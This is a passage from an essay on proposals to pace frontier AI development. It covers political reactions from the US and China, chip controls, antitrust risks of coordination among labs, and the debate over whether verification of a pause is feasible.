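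Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, quickly expressed support, and that Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers and said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, because whoever wins AI wins.

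China's commerce ministry also criticised the essay, and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. The criticism had some basis, because the essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

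Amodei combines the two because the further ahead the United States is, the longer it can go slowly and the more time it has to respond to a secret programme. Gan's model supports this up to a point. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which roughly represents chip controls, adds 1.3 months to the 12 it needs to catch up. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader, which represents better security, adds 2.9 months. But China would have to agree to a mutual pause, and it is unlikely to see one as fair if the same proposal is designed to keep it behind. Better security causes the longer delay in the model and is probably also less provocative than chip controls, since every company is entitled to protect its own systems.

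Exame, citing Reuters, reports that the US and Chinese governments planned to discuss frontier AI risks in mid-September, and that the subject might come up when Trump met Xi Jinping on 24 September.

### Antitrust law

American companies face a legal problem in agreeing even among themselves to slow AI development, before any agreement with China. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products looks a lot like one. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat coordinated pacing as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. It finds that existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection.

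Anthropic's pledge may carry less antitrust risk, since companies are generally allowed to respond to what their competitors do in public if each decides for itself. But companies that exchanged start dates and chip counts to check on one another would make this defence harder, because they would be creating the sort of record that prosecutors look for in a cartel case. Having an evaluator publish the same finding to everyone would probably be less risky, though no court has ruled on it.

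The legal uncertainty does harm even if the companies would win in court. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper, describes real concern inside the companies that working together on safety will attract regulators' scrutiny. A Lawfare article on Anthropic's pledge repeats its author's earlier argument that actual and perceived legal risk discourages such work, and that policymakers could offer clearer protection.

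Others think the companies should not get an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new rules would burden small companies and protect large ones like Anthropic. It also questions METR's independence, citing personal and financial ties to Anthropic's leaders. These suspicions also affect detection, because a competitor will give little weight to evidence from an evaluator it thinks favors its rival.

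A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves. Amodei also prefers regulation, because it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate. But the companies would have to wait for the government to act, and the president has refused.

### Begin now, wait, or refuse

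Some people think verification is already good enough to start with. Choussat and Khoja would send inspectors into the companies with existing tools, and the Continuations blog would accept counting gigawatts. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) argues for slowing down first, to buy time to build defences against covert development. Starting with current verification makes sense if the early pause is short and its limits are coarse, because a rival can't gain much in a few months and evaluators can check the largest jobs at known sites. It makes less sense for a long pause between states, which would give a state time to gain an advantage from hidden chips.

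*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which was signed by employees, is more cautious and states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the frontier deliberately. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred "pacing" to "pause" as a goal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's proposal an extremely complex form of arms control and argues that the race can't slow down.

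These two camps disagree less than their tone suggests, and both could be right. The optimists are mostly considering a limit on large runs or new buildings, while the pessimists are considering the pace of AI research as a whole, which is much harder to observe.

Better detection would not persuade people who object to the pause itself. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the employees' statement but thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because a plan seemed better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had come out against slowing down two days before Amodei's essay appeared (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). A pause also delays whatever good the next models would do, even if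 monitoring is perfect.

Trump's objection is also of this kind. A government that would rather race than see both sides stop will not agree to a pause at any detection rate, and the only way to change its mind is to change what it thinks it would win or lose. Altman seems to have understood this. As Alberto reports it, his indirect reply to Trump pointed out that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize and did not mention verification.
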